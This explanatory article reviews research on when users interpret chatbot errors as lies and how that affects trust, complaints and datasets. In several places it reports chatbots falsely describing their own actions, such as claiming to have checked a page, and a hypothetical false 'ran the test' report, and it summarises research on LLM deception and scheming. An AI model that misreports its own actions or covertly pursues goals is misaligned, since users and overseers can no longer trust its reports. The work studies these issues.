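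Students who knew how models work still used mental language to describe them. One wrote that ChatGPT "start to believe the wrong and share it" after learning from people's repeated mistakes. Another said they recognised hallucinations when the model was "using big words to make it seem intelligent". Beginners may go further. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a study by Rapp and colleagues in which novice users often took nonsensical answers as signs that the system was acting independently, rather than as simple mistakes.

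The student survey is weak evidence of how common it is to believe that chatbots lie. The questions used the word "hallucination", so students who believed this had little opportunity to say so. The students also answered under their own names for a university course and could look things up, so some may have given explanations they had read rather than the ones that come to mind when a chatbot misleads them.

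### What turns an error into a lie

Interviews and chat records suggest that an error can look like a lie when the chatbot sounds confident, insists after being corrected, apologizes and then repeats the error, or makes a false claim about its own actions. Harm to the user may have the same effect. Harm is the only one of these features tested in a relevant experiment, but that experiment involved a robot and found the opposite effect. The evidence for the other features is observational.

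Much of the evidence comes from *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis in linguistics at Radboud University. Erdal searched WildChat, a large public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for users who noticed an error and pursued it. He found 24 such conversations and analysed six closely. They show what users type when no researcher is asking them questions, but they can't show how often people accuse chatbots of lying, because he selected conversations in which the user pressed the point.

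**Confident tone.** One of Banks's interviewees had asked a chatbot how to use jumper cables. The instructions were wrong and incomplete, but "it sounded really confident". Several students made the same complaint. A confident tone makes an error easier to miss. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-written false answers. Once someone notices the error, the same tone can look like a pretence of knowledge. But people who make honest errors are also confident, so tone is weak evidence of whether the speaker believed the statement. Neither the interviews nor the student survey shows that a hesitant version of the same false answer would have seemed more honest.

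**Insistence after correction.** Landymore (2026) describes a video that spread widely in September 2026, in which a content creator asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three, spelled out the word with all four e's, and kept to its answer through repeated corrections. The headline, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, calls this gaslighting, a word for making people doubt what they can plainly see. Banks's interviewee used the same word about the holiday chat, in which the chatbot also stood by what it had made up.

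A chatbot that repeats a false answer after being corrected looks dishonest because the correction removes the excuse of ignorance. A person who has just spelled out four e's and still says "three" is joking or lying, but a chatbot may be unable to use the correction. One funny exchange also can't show how most people would interpret such insistence. In one of Erdal's conversations, a user argued with ChatGPT, partly in capital letters, about the origin and lyrics of a hymn. The user treated ChatGPT as ignorant and overconfident but never accused it of deceit.

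When a chatbot apologises for an error and then repeats it, the repetition can look deliberate because the chatbot has already admitted that the earlier answer was wrong. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) criticises apologies that do not indicate how the chatbot will avoid the error next time. Shoufan and Esmaeil add that an apology can make students think the model has accepted a correction when it has only become more agreeable.

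In two of Erdal's conversations, users reacted differently to much the same failure. In one, ChatGPT gave a user three dead links to a laptop manufacturer's support page, apologizing after each complaint. The user protested at having to find the page alone and called ChatGPT "a robot" and "mister", but accused it only of being useless. In the other, ChatGPT gave a series of dead links for downloading software, and the user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?"

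Repetition alone can't explain the difference, because the user who suspected fakes had specific reasons for suspicion that the laptop owner lacked. This user had begun by telling ChatGPT to play an unrestricted character that makes up answers when it doesn't know them. The links also had odd names that seemed to have been invented to fit the request.

A third user reported an error but made no accusation. ChatGPT had quoted a passage from the Greek writer Pausanias that was not on the page it linked to. The user pointed this out, and ChatGPT repeated the passage. The user then asked for the full text of the section, received another invented version and left. Erdal interprets the request as a test of competence. Nobody can tell from the record whether the user thought ChatGPT was lying, and the same is true of everyone who leaves without complaining.

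**False claims about its own actions.** After the third dead link, ChatGPT suggested that the page "may have changed since I last checked", though it had not checked any page. People usually know what they themselves have just done, so a false report about it is harder to excuse than a false report about a hymn. A false "I ran the test and it passed" is suspicious for the same reason. In principle, such claims should be among the strongest reasons to suspect a lie, but the laptop owner did not respond to ChatGPT's claim, perhaps because it sounded plausible.

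The reasonable level of suspicion depends on what information the chatbot has about itself, such as a record of its commands. In the letter-counting video, ChatGPT also said it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee later explained that the voice mode used an older model. Users cannot easily tell whether a chatbot has this kind of information.

**Harm to the user.** Banks's interviewees often mentioned danger, lost money and lost trust when they explained why the holiday chat was bad, but condemning the behaviour is different from calling it a lie. Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed the polluting robot less when people fell ill. If this holds for chatbots, serious harm may lead people to accuse the company instead of the machine. No one seems to have tested this.

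### When the chatbot explains itself

Users can also ask the chatbot why it was wrong, and its reply may change how they explain the error. In one exchange, a user asked ChatGPT about fake websites, and it answered, "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading them. The user replied with a crude moral rebuke. The dead links could have been failures until then, but after the confession the user treated them as deliberate deception.

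The confession is poor evidence of deception. ChatGPT was playing a character, and a confession is a likely continuation after an accusation. It might have confessed even if nothing in the model had represented the links as fake. Erdal calls this *performative accountability*, meaning that the chatbot produces the kind of account the user's question calls for but has no memory of why it gave the earlier answer. On this view, a user who suspects a lie can prompt a confession that seems to confirm it.

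Erdal's own material shows that a chatbot does not always adopt the term a user suggests. In another conversation, GPT-4 gave the wrong number for an asteroid and corrected it when the user objected. When the user asked, "did you hallucinate?", GPT-4 denied it and said that it could not hallucinate because it lacks human sensations. After the user pointed out that hallucination in AI is well known, GPT-4 accepted the word as a metaphor but still preferred to call the mistake an error. Erdal suggests that this happened because the model's training data largely predated the popular use of the term.

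In the asteroid conversation, the user thought the chatbot was unreliable but still asked it to diagnose its own unreliability. People seem to like such explanations. In the *Who's Sorry Now* experiment (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error, although they had no clear preference when the error was an invented citation. A chatbot could therefore satisfy a user with a false explanation.

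### How much of a mind people ascribe

People are probably more likely to see a chatbot's insistence or false apology as deceit if they think chatbots can have intentions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short message can change that belief.

In November 2024, researchers assigned 470 adults in the United States, none with expertise in computing, to one of four groups. Three groups watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched no video. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and an explanation of how models learn from data. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

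The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups by statistically analyzing which ratings went together. "Having intentions" and "holding beliefs" fell into a group they call emotional, along with free will and self-awareness. "Knowing things" and "remembering things" fell into the cognitive group.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional capacities, including intentions and beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
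| Cognitive capacities, including knowledge and memory | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Physiological capacities, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the emotional and cognitive ratings by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were doing more than repeating the video. The machine and tool videos did not have this effect. A second study of 604 people in August 2025, which used ten of the capacities, found the same effect.

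Even after the companion video, the average rating for the group that includes intentions stayed near the bottom of the scale. This seems inconsistent with how readily Kneer's participants called a robot a liar. But they judged a particular robot with a stated belief and an obvious motive, whereas Chen and colleagues asked about language models in general. People may deny that chatbots have intentions and still call one a liar when the circumstances seem to justify it.

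The gap between the two groups of capacities also suggests that people who think a chatbot knows a great deal but intends very little may suppose it knew the right answer and gave a wrong one anyway. Since English speakers weigh belief more heavily than intention when judging whether something is a lie, these people could say "it lied" without imagining any plan behind the answer. Chen and colleagues did not ask about lying, so this is a conjecture, as is the idea that companion messages lead to more accusations.

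The second study also tested how people respond to unreliable answers by having them answer eight factual questions with the help of an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there is completely banned. Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent answers but only 62% of the contradictory ones. Whether an answer was correct made no reliable difference to agreement, since the questions were chosen to be hard. People can explain a false answer only if they notice that it is false, and participants noticed contradictions much more than falsehoods.

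The videos did not change how often participants agreed with Theta overall, but those who had watched the machine video agreed less often with contradictory answers (57%). So describing a model as a machine may make people slightly more alert to visible faults.

### The dispute over "lie" and "hallucination"

If a five-minute video can shift what people believe about chatbots, the choice of a single word might too. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) argues for the bluntest word, "lie". He observes that newcomers expect a computer to be right because decades of science fiction have taught them to, and ChatGPT's fluency seems to confirm it. He thinks they need a warning they will understand at once, such as "ChatGPT will lie to you".

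Many readers had objected that lying requires intent and that a machine has none. Willison agrees that the machine has no intent. He calls language models "fancy matrix arithmetic" and thinks people should not treat them as having opinions or feelings. But he sees people's trust in false answers as a separate problem from their belief that a mind produces them, and a more urgent one. He thinks a warning that first explains why "lie", "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are all inaccurate would lose its audience. Once people know that the system is unreliable, he expects them to be easier to convince that it has no mind.

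Calling a false answer a "lie" may make people cautious, but it may also mislead them about what to watch for. A liar knows the truth and withholds it, so people naturally look for a motive or demand a confession. Neither helps when a model has guessed. Someone who thinks of chatbots as liars might also be less careful when a chatbot has no apparent reason to lie, as with a routine request for a citation.

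*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) objects more broadly to the assumption that human-like behaviour in a model deserves human-like judgments of intention and fault. This is a strong objection to calling every false answer a lie. It is weaker when there is evidence that the model represented its statement as false, because "error" would then be the misleading word.

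Researchers do not always use words for dishonesty the way laypeople do. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) separates deception from hallucination but, following researchers who study animals, defines deception without reference to intent. Under this definition, deception is a misrepresentation that can influence the recipient's behaviour, typically to the deceiver's benefit. A newspaper reader who learns that a model "deceived" someone will probably assume much more than this definition requires.

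Calling a false answer a "hallucination" avoids accusing the chatbot of lying, but the term is defined inconsistently. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases and found 333 publications that defined it for language models, with definitions that varied and sometimes contradicted each other. Around 2000, computer vision researchers used the word for something useful, adding plausible detail to a blurred image.

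Maleki and colleagues also report objections from psychiatry. A hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. The metaphor may also add to the stigma of mental illness, especially schizophrenia, by using one of its symptoms as a name for machine errors. "Confabulation" and "delusion", two of the proposed replacements, may add to stigma in the same way. Maleki and colleagues prefer terms such as "fact fabrication". But in everyday English, fabricating evidence is deliberate, so the term suggests intent, which "hallucination" does not.

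Others prefer the term "bullshit", in Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for truth. The Decoder quotes researchers who argue that a chatbot's inaccuracy can't be a misperception, because the system isn't trying to convey anything it believes or perceives. They warn that the term "hallucination" makes people overestimate these systems and look for remedies that may not exist. The Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* adds that ascribing agency to chatbots may shift blame away from the people who program and use them.

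Kneer and Stuart's research gives this worry some support, since participants who blamed an AI system more tended to blame the humans involved less. It does not show that using a different word for false answers would change how people assign blame. Calling the answers "bullshit" would probably not stop people from ascribing agency to chatbots either, because most people know the word as an insult for human speakers.

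No published experiment appears to have described the same false answer to people in different words and measured whom they blamed or how much they trusted the next answer. The videos used by Chen and colleagues come closest, but they differed in much more than a word. A simple, direct test would have participants read about a chatbot that invented a believable citation, with one group told that it "lied", another that it "hallucinated" and a third that it "made an error". Participants would then divide the blame between the chatbot, the company and the user, and decide whether to check the chatbot's next citation. The "lied" group should check most often if Willison is right, and blame the company least if the *Scientific American* article is right.

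## How a suspected lie changes trust

Someone who catches a chatbot in a false answer has to decide whether to rely on its next one. Research on trust between people suggests that this decision depends on how the person explains the false answer. A breach of trust is a *competence violation* if people put it down to lack of ability, as when a false answer looks like an honest error or a malfunction. It is an *integrity violation* if they put it down to bad intent or lack of principle, as when the answer looks like a lie. Carelessness can be either, because a speaker who failed to check may have lacked the skill or may not have cared.

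### The accountant's tax return

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, presented the same fault as a failure of either competence or integrity. They asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter confronts the applicant about an accusation that, in her last job, she filed a return understating a client's capital gains. In one version she is accused of not knowing the tax code well enough, and in the other of understating the gains on purpose. The recruiter has no proof. The applicant either apologises and says it will not happen again, or denies the accusation and blames office politics.

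In a pilot study, 71 other students rated the applicant from 1 to 7 just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her reply.

| Average rating, before and after | Accused of ignorance | Accused of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Her competence | 5.64, then 2.68 | 5.57, then 3.68 |
| Her integrity | 5.32, then 3.51 | 5.11, then 2.14 |
| Likelihood of hiring her | 5.28, then 3.26 | 4.84, then 2.00 |
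| Willingness to take a risk on her | 3.91, then 2.43 | 3.63, then 2.15 |

Her hiring rating fell by 2.84 points after the accusation of intent and by 2.02 after the accusation of ignorance, but willingness to take a risk on her fell by 1.48 points in both versions. Kim and colleagues tested whether each rating fell but did not test whether one accusation did more harm than the other, so the pilot is only modest evidence that suspected dishonesty does more harm than apparent ignorance.

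In the main experiment, the best reply depended on the accusation. When she was accused of ignorance, her hiring rating was higher if she apologised (4.56) than if she denied it (4.22). Denial worked better when she was accused of intent, with a rating of 4.45 compared with 3.57 for an apology. An apology admits guilt, which does little harm when the fault was ignorance but confirms that she was dishonest when the accusation was intent. Ratings of her integrity and the responsibilities students would give her followed the same pattern, but ratings of her competence and willingness to take a risk on her did not.

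A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling by the state accountancy board that found the applicant guilty or innocent. When she was guilty and had apologised, students were almost as willing to hire her after a deliberate fault (4.07) as after one caused by ignorance (4.21). When she was guilty and had denied it, both ratings were about 2.8. When an applicant had only made a mistake but falsely denied it, students rated her integrity at 2.62, about the same as that of an applicant who had misfiled on purpose and admitted it (2.63). A chatbot that insists on a wrong answer may likewise turn a competence violation into an integrity violation, though the experiment involved only a human.

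### Why one lie should outweigh one error

Kim and colleagues explain the difference by what people infer from a single act. People assume that only a capable person can do something difficult, but that even a capable person sometimes fails, so they treat one success as strong evidence of ability and one failure as weak evidence against it. They treat one lie as strong evidence of dishonesty because they assume that an honest person would not lie at all. One true statement is only weak evidence of honesty, since dishonest people also tell the truth when it suits them.

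One apparent lie can change a user's trust far more than several truthful answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user is 90% sure that a chatbot is honest. She assumes that an honest chatbot lies in one answer out of 1,000 and that a dishonest chatbot lies in one out of 10. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, one apparent lie would cut her confidence in the chatbot's honesty to 8%, while ten truthful answers would raise it only to 96%.

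Now suppose she thinks the same false answer was an error. She was 90% sure that the chatbot was competent, and she assumes that a competent chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong and an incompetent one gets six in 20 wrong. After the error, she is 60% sure that it is competent. A suspected lie should also affect her trust more widely than an error would. An error about a hymn gives her little reason to doubt the chatbot's arithmetic, but a lie gives her reason to doubt any answer, including an apology.

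This argument may be weaker for machines, because people may expect a machine to perform equally well every time. If the user thinks a competent chatbot is wrong only once in 100 answers, a single error reduces her confidence in its competence to 23%. Zhang (2021), who analysed 743 observations from an online experiment on robot failures, also reports that the distinction between competence and integrity violations needs some qualification for machines.

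A speaker suspected of lying can seem more competent than one suspected of ignorance. In the first main experiment by Kim and colleagues, students rated the applicant's competence at about 5.7 when the applicant was accused of acting intentionally and about 4.5 when accused of ignorance. Similarly, a user who thinks a chatbot knew the right answer and hid it may keep asking it questions it seems to have no reason to lie about.

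### A robot that broke its promise

The closest test of this prediction on a machine used a small humanoid robot called Echo. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play ten rounds of a shooting game against it. Echo promised not to use a power-up that freezes the other player's spaceship, then used it in the third round. It said "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" to some participants and "Yes! You're immobilized!" to others. After the round, it either apologised or denied pressing the button.

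In the next round, participants could freeze Echo in return. Of those who had heard it celebrate, 45% froze it, compared with 21% of those who had heard it blame the wrong button. The rate was highest (60%) when Echo had celebrated and then denied everything, and lowest (14%) when it had blamed the wrong button and apologised.

The explanation Echo had given no longer made a significant difference on the two later occasions when participants could freeze it. Before the last of these, Echo had passed up a chance to freeze them again, which may have restored some goodwill. But in a questionnaire after the game, participants who had received an apology trusted Echo less if it had celebrated (2.88 out of 7) than if it had said it pressed the wrong button (3.54).

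Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that Echo had lied to them. The average was 5.56 out of 7, and it was still 5.05 among those who had heard the innocent explanation and an apology. Many people saw a broken promise as a lie even when the robot called it an accident. The more strongly participants agreed that Echo had lied, the less they trusted it, with a correlation of −0.56. But they gave both ratings after the game, so general annoyance with the robot could have influenced both.

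The experiment supports the prediction in the short term. Its main limitation is that Echo broke a promise in a game, whereas chatbots usually mislead people by stating something false. Freezing an opponent in revenge also differs from refusing to believe what it says next.

### Ascribed minds and accepted advice

A user who suspects a lie usually assumes that the chatbot knew better. Believing that a chatbot knows a lot should normally increase trust, so the suspicion may both raise and lower trust. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) measured part of this by asking 410 adults in the United States to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten of these, such as knowing, planning and reasoning, represented intelligence, and the other ten, such as happiness, fear and guilt, represented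 experience. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

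People who ascribed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. Those who rated its intelligence ten points higher switched to its answer about three more times per 100 disagreements. People who ascribed more experience to it, such as emotion, took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people treat knowledge and memory as signs of reliability, but may see an emotional machine as biased or unpredictable.

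People's stated trust did not always match their behavior. Participants also rated whether ChatGPT was conscious. Those who gave higher ratings said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but if anything they followed it slightly less often (−0.10). People who say they trust a chatbot may therefore still be cautious about following its advice.

The study cannot show that ascribing intelligence to an AI causes people to take its advice. The researchers measured participants' beliefs but did not change them, and enthusiasm for AI could raise both the belief and the advice-taking. Ratings were similar whichever task came first, so the quiz probably did not produce the beliefs. The videos in the experiment by Chen and colleagues changed people's beliefs, but not how often they agreed with a model overall. The companion video raised ratings of both cognitive and emotional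 capacities, which may have had opposite effects on trust that cancelled out.

None of the 20 mental states concerned honesty or an intention to deceive, so the study does not show whether someone who thinks ChatGPT is both clever and dishonest would take its advice.

### Users who saw incompetence

ChatGPT users do not always suspect dishonesty when they get a false answer. Zhan and colleagues surveyed users in Britain and the United States, using "deceptive" as their own label for any false or misleading output. The two most common kinds, which few people would call lies, were oversimplified answers (encountered by 54% of respondents) and outdated information (42%).

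Of the 12 respondents interviewed, nine stressed that ChatGPT is not conscious and does not deceive on purpose. One said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence."

Four of the 12 interviewees said they had lost trust after finding errors. Others had expected errors from the start, and some came to trust ChatGPT more as they found uses for it. But eight said they had cut back on using it for the kind of task where it had failed. So people can use a chatbot less without suspecting a lie, and even without trusting it less overall. So few interviewees suspected dishonesty that the study cannot show whether suspicion would have made people stop using ChatGPT sooner.

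Trust also varied by subject. Several interviewees relied on ChatGPT more for language tasks than for political questions. A preprint summarised by HERA compares people's trust in an AI system with their trust in a human expert of equal ability, and finds that the match between the two varies considerably across domains. Losing some trust in a chatbot may therefore benefit someone who had trusted it too much on a subject.

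### Apologies after errors and after lies

Chatbots often apologise when users point out an error, and Ashktorab and colleagues tested which apologies people prefer. They wrote three short chats in which a user, Alice, catches a chatbot in an error. In one, it suggests nursing or teaching to a woman who likes solving problems. In another, it gets the time of a reservation wrong because of a time zone. In the third, it invents a citation about mindfulness. Participants compared three kinds of apology in pairs: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the error, and an empathic one that acknowledged the trouble it had caused Alice. They generally preferred the explanation, but for the biased career advice they preferred the empathic apology.

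After each error, participants also rated whether they would trust the chatbot to answer correctly next time. They were significantly more willing to trust it after the wrong reservation time than after the invented citation or the biased advice. An invented citation looks more like a lie than a time-zone slip does, so this fits the prediction that suspected lies reduce trust more than other errors do. But an invented citation may also seem more incompetent, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they thought the chatbot had lied.

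A preferred apology does not necessarily restore trust. Every apology came with a correct answer and every chat ended with Alice thanking the chatbot, so the experiment could not show what would have happened without an apology. When the chatbot explained the invented citation, it said that it made mistakes because it generates answers from patterns without checking them in real time, which implies that it will make more. The accountant, by contrast, promised that her fault would not recur.

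Promises seem to affect trust in machines too. In an experiment described by the University of Michigan, 164 people checked the work of a virtual robot that sometimes loaded the wrong boxes. They rated its integrity higher when it apologised for an error than when it denied one, and higher still when it promised to do better. Loading the wrong box is a failure of competence, but the robot's response still affected how honest it seemed.

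EEDesignIt's *Do Robots Lie?* describes a driving simulation in which Kantwon Rogers and colleagues studied apologies for a real deception. Participants had to rush a friend to hospital, and a robot assistant warned them of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival they learned there had been no police, and the robot gave one of several replies. According to SciTechDaily, 341 people took part online and 20 in person.

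None of the robot's replies fully restored trust after it lied. A plain "I'm sorry" worked better than apologies that admitted the deception. Of those that admitted it, the most effective explained that the robot had lied to stop an emotional driver from speeding.

A plain apology leaves room for an innocent explanation, such as a faulty sensor. People therefore seem to lose more trust over the same false warning when they know it was a lie, as predicted. The result also gives designers an awkward incentive, because the least informative apology repaired the most trust. Kim and colleagues found a similar incentive for people. When an applicant was guilty of deliberate misfiling, students rated her integrity no lower if she had falsely denied it than if she had confessed.

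### A friendly manner makes falsehoods more credible

All these reactions depend on people noticing that something is wrong, and a chatbot's style can make that less likely. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar gave 477 people an invented AI health assistant that answered their question with false information. Some groups got a more conversational version than others. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

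The more conversational assistant seemed more credible, even when the claim was absurd. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and do not notice emotions. Because the researchers assigned the styles, this is better evidence of cause than the correlations between attributing a mind to a chatbot and trusting it. Users who later discover the falsehood may feel more betrayed by a friendly chatbot than by a dry one, but the experiment covered only a single exchange and did not test this.

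The researchers also varied how participants could check the answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer before continuing, some could click one if they wished, and the rest had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked, including the nearly half who did so when clicking was optional. Those who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so their lower trust may not be entirely due to what they learned from the check.

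### Which errors companies hear about

A company learns of a false answer from its users only if someone notices the error and reports it. Trust affects both steps, as well as how many people keep using the product.

In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, 44% of respondents said they checked ChatGPT's answers occasionally, and only 9% said they always did. Most interviewees decided whether to check based on how much was at stake. They also found it hard to check answers on unfamiliar subjects, where they most needed to. One said of such cases, "I would take [ChatGPT's response] as the truth."

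After receiving answers that the researchers classed as deceptive, 54% of respondents kept using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Respondents who checked every answer were more likely to cut back, and those who checked sometimes were more likely to continue as before. The survey may underestimate how many people stop, because it included only those who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months.

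There is less evidence about complaints. Most interviewees told ChatGPT when it was wrong, but more of them reported no improvement afterwards than reported an improvement. One interviewee did not bother to complain, saying, "Well, that's wrong. That's kind of the end of it."

Mostly, we can only infer how a suspected lie affects whether users check answers, complain or leave. In *When the Bot Breaks the Script*, Xiang, Kim and Jensen (2025) propose to study whether a chatbot that breaks the norms of conversation seems less trustworthy, and whether this leads users to verify its answers. Their study would cover checking, but not complaining or leaving. Someone who suspects a lie might complain more out of anger, or less because they expect the company to ignore them.

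Trust would change the number of reports even if people in every group were equally likely to report the errors they notice. The invented figures below compare three groups of equal size.

| | Trusting users | Wary users | Users who suspect lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers they receive | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400, because they use the chatbot less |
| Errors they notice | 100 | 500 | 280 |
| Errors they report, at 30% of those noticed | 30 | 150 | 84 |

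The trusting users believe the most false answers and report the fewest. If wary users began to suspect lying, reports would fall from 150 to 84, even though the chatbot would be no more accurate. Reports would also fall if a friendlier style turned wary users into trusting ones. A company that counted only reports could mistake either drop for an improvement in the chatbot.

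## What complaints about lying chatbots measure

Users complain to companies about false answers, and they also complain publicly in app-store reviews and on social media. Researchers have collected millions of these reviews and posts, and some of the resulting papers and news stories describe chatbots that lie or scheme. A complaint is good evidence that an answer made someone unhappy but much weaker evidence of a lie, because the people who write, collect and classify complaints usually can't tell what the model represented as true.

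### From a false answer to a dataset

Suppose the programmer in the earlier example discovers that the chatbot never ran the test. Several things have to happen before researchers can count this incident in a study of lying chatbots.

The programmer has to notice the false report, and may never do so if the repaired code works. The programmer then has to explain it, and may decide that it was a lie. The programmer must then complain, perhaps in a one-star review that reads "This bot lies about running tests." Many people skip this step, like the interviewee in the survey by Zhan and colleagues who saw that an answer was wrong and took it no further. A researcher then has to find the review, and a search for "lying" or "made up" would miss it because it contains neither phrase. Someone also has to put the review in a category, and if the nearest one is "fabricated information", the accusation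 of lying is lost from the data.

Each step can also add things that don't belong:

| Step | What drops out | What slips in |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Falsehoods that the user believes | True answers that the user thinks are false |
| Explaining | Uncertainty about the cause | A motive |
| Reporting | Users who shrug, leave or may not share their work | Jokes, exaggerations and repeats of other people's stories |
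| Searching | Complaints in unexpected words | Posts that use the same words about something else |
| Classifying | The user's own explanation | The researchers' explanation |

Nobody examines the model at any step. The programmer's review would read the same if a faulty script had returned "passed".

### Three million app reviews

Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, studied reviews of 90 apps with AI features, including chatbots, image generators and educational apps. The reviews came from the Google and Apple app stores and dated from January 2022 to December 2024. The researchers narrowed them down in stages:

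| Stage | Approximate number of reviews |
|---|---|
| Collected | 3,000,000 |
| Contain a word about AI, such as "bot" or "assistant" | 350,000 |
| Also contain a phrase about false or senseless output | 20,000 |
| Read by two researchers | 1,000 |
| Judged to report a hallucination | 350 |

The phrases in the second filter included "wrong info", "gibberish", "made up", "can't trust this" and "bot is lying". A program then ranked the remaining 20,000 reviews by how likely they were to report a hallucination. A review ranked higher if it used several of these phrases, sounded very negative or gave only one or two stars.

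The paper's main figure is that about 1.75% of the filtered reviews reported hallucinations. This is 350 out of 20,000, but the researchers read only 1,000 of those reviews, and 35% of the ones they read reported hallucinations. The 1.75% is therefore a minimum, correct only if none of the 19,000 unread reviews reported a hallucination. If the unread reviews were like the ones they read, the total would be about 7,000. The true number is probably between 350 and 7,000, since the ranking was meant to put the likeliest candidates first. All of these figures measure how often reviews report hallucinations, not how often chatbots' answers contain them.

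The paper is unclear about how the researchers chose the 1,000 reviews. One passage describes a random sample from each category of app, and another describes taking the 1,000 that ranked highest. This affects another finding, that reviews reporting a hallucination averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI but reported no hallucination. Massenon and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how much hallucinations annoy users. But if they read the highest-ranked reviews, part of the gap comes from the ranking, which favoured low ratings.

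Most of the 350 reviews were complaints about wrong or useless output. Factual errors made up 38%, such as a travel app's description of Paris as the capital of England. Senseless or irrelevant output made up 25%, and invented details, such as a spice called "solar-salt" in a recipe, made up 15%. The rest were about contradictions, sudden changes of tone, endless repetition and malformed images, such as an avatar with three hands.

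Lying is not one of these seven types. Invented details come closest, and the researchers describe users who reported them as thinking that the AI was actively making things up. But, as in Banks's interviews, "made up" need not imply intent, and a reviewer who suspected a lie would be put in the same category as one who suspected a glitch.

The phrase in the paper's title, "My AI is lying to me", appears in the introduction as an example of how users might feel, and the paper does not attribute it to any review. The paper also doesn't count words for lying. Its list of typical expressions in the 350 reviews includes "wrong" (150 times), "incorrect" (120), "false" (95) and "made up" (70), but neither "lie" nor "lying". Some reviewers must have used such words, because "lie" is a leading word in one of the topics that a program found in the reviews, along with "invented" and "not real". The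 list of expressions is only a selection, so it can't show how rare the accusation was, but it suggests that most of these reviewers described what was wrong with the output and didn't discuss the chatbot's motives.

### Complaints on Reddit

People write longer accounts on the discussion site Reddit than in app reviews. For *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit discussions of seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2025. After filtering, they had 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments.

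A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then extracted each risk that users described and assigned it to one of seven categories from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a test on 200 entries, it chose the same category as the researchers 87% of the time.

| Category | Share of reported risks |
|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | 58.4% |
| Accountability and transparency | 16.4% |
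| Security and resilience | 9.3% |
| Safety | 6.4% |
| Fairness | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 3.9% |
| Explainability | 1.2% |

Reliability is the most common complaint here too, but accusations of lying have no category of their own. A post about false citations would normally count as a reliability problem, whether its writer called them lies or errors. Under transparency, Li and colleagues have a narrower label that contains the word "deceptive", but it covers chatbots whose human-like design misleads people about what they are.

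The researchers dropped every comment of ten words or fewer to exclude replies such as "lol" and "thanks". This filter may also have removed blunt accusations such as "ChatGPT lied to me again". The study therefore can't show how often Reddit users think chatbots lie, although it is better evidence that unreliable answers bother them more often than privacy or bias does.

### Screenshots of scheming

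The two studies above treat accusations of lying as reports of unreliability, whereas a third can treat a report of odd behaviour as evidence of hidden aims. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts in which users shared screenshots of AI misbehaviour or links to the conversations. The three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers did not intend.

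Their search collected posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word related to scheming or an expression of alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. The words related to scheming came from 175 base terms, which included "lie", "deceive", "dishonest" and "gaslight", but also "hallucinate", "glitch" and "problem". The expressions of alarm included "terrifying", "wtf", "Skynet" and a skull emoji. As a result, the search collected many posts in which nobody had accused an AI of anything deliberate.

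| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screening by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents in those posts | 698 |

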